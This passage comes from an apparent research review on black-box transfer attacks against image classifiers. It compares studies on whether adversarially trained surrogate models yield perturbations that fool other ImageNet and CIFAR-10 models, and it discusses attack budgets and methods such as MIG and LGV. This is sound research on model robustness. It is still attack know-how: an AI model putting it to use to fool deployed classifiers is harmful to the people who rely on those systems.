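TA-Bench doesn't include Model Alignment, but the pattern of Model Alignment's success suggests that it works differently from mild adversarial training. Springer and colleagues found that attacks transferred much better to robust targets as the surrogate became more robust. Ma and colleagues found that alignment with ResNet-18 raised attack success by almost 27 points against an ordinary ResNet-50, but only from 48.1% to 52.2% against an adversarially trained one. Yang and colleagues' results with a slightly robust teacher showed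 that soft labels can also add to mild robustness.

### Do more robust models make better surrogates?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether robust models make better surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarially trained models are better surrogates than ordinary ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) finds no consistent correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transfer.

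*Defense That Attacks* used four small architectures as surrogates and attacked eight larger ones, with an ordinary and a robust version of each. It trained the robust models against per-pixel changes of only 2/255. Its attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one, and could change each pixel by up to 16/255.

Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on 181 models trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They took their robust models from RobustBench, a public collection of defended classifiers, and limited perturbations to 4/255 on ImageNet. The table compares the percentage of ImageNet images that the targets misclassified. For Fenaux and colleagues, the robust surrogate is the one with median robustness, and the rates are averages over all nine attacks.

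| Surrogate | Target | *Defense That Attacks*, 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | Ordinary | 21.7 | 24.2 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 67.1 | 57.4 |
| Robust | Ordinary | 73.4 | 32.4 |
| None (clean images) | Robust | 35.7 | 28.3 |
| Ordinary | Robust | 51.9 | 30.0 |
| Robust | Robust | 86.8 | 32.6 |

In both studies, a robust surrogate was better against robust targets, though the gain was much smaller in the second. Against ordinary targets, the robust surrogate was six points better in one study and 25 points worse in the other.

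The attack budget is a likely reason. In *Defense That Attacks*, it was eight times the budget used in adversarial training, so the attack could still fool the surrogate. RobustBench evaluates its ImageNet models at 4/255, the same budget that Fenaux and colleagues gave the attacker. An image that barely fools the surrogate is unlikely to fool another model. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound on transfer also falls as the attack becomes less likely to fool the surrogate.

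TA-Bench supports this explanation because it changes the budget but not the surrogate or the attack. With the stronger attack, the slightly robust ResNet-50 beat the ordinary one at 16/255 and lost to it at 8/255. The strength of adversarial training probably matters too, since Springer and colleagues found that transfer to ordinary targets peaked at low strength and then declined.

Fenaux and colleagues found no correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success. They used ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the least to the most robust, to attack other defended models. The correlation ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, but with only ten surrogates, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance. They left out ordinary networks, so their results can't show whether a little robustness is better than none.

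In *Defense That Attacks*, the robust version of a network was the better surrogate in 27 of 32 pairings with ordinary targets. Three of the five exceptions involved closely related networks, such as DenseNet-121 attacking DenseNet-201. An ordinary network may share narrow features with a close relative, and adversarial training would remove some of them. The paper gives a similar explanation, based on maps of which pixels influenced each prediction. In its example, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. The maps fit the shared-features explanation, but a few examples can't establish it.

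Of the nine attacks Fenaux and colleagues tested, only LGV stayed highly effective against ordinary CIFAR-10 models when it started from a robust surrogate. Starting from the most robust model, it caused a 95.5% error rate, compared with 31.9% for Admix and 32.8% for VNI-FGSM, another momentum attack. They suggest that LGV's fine-tuning removed the model's robustness. Against defended targets, the same LGV attack caused only a 16.1% error rate, while VNI-FGSM reached 27.8%. If their explanation is right, fine-tuning can make a surrogate more or less robust, and the best point to stop depends on how robust the hidden target is.
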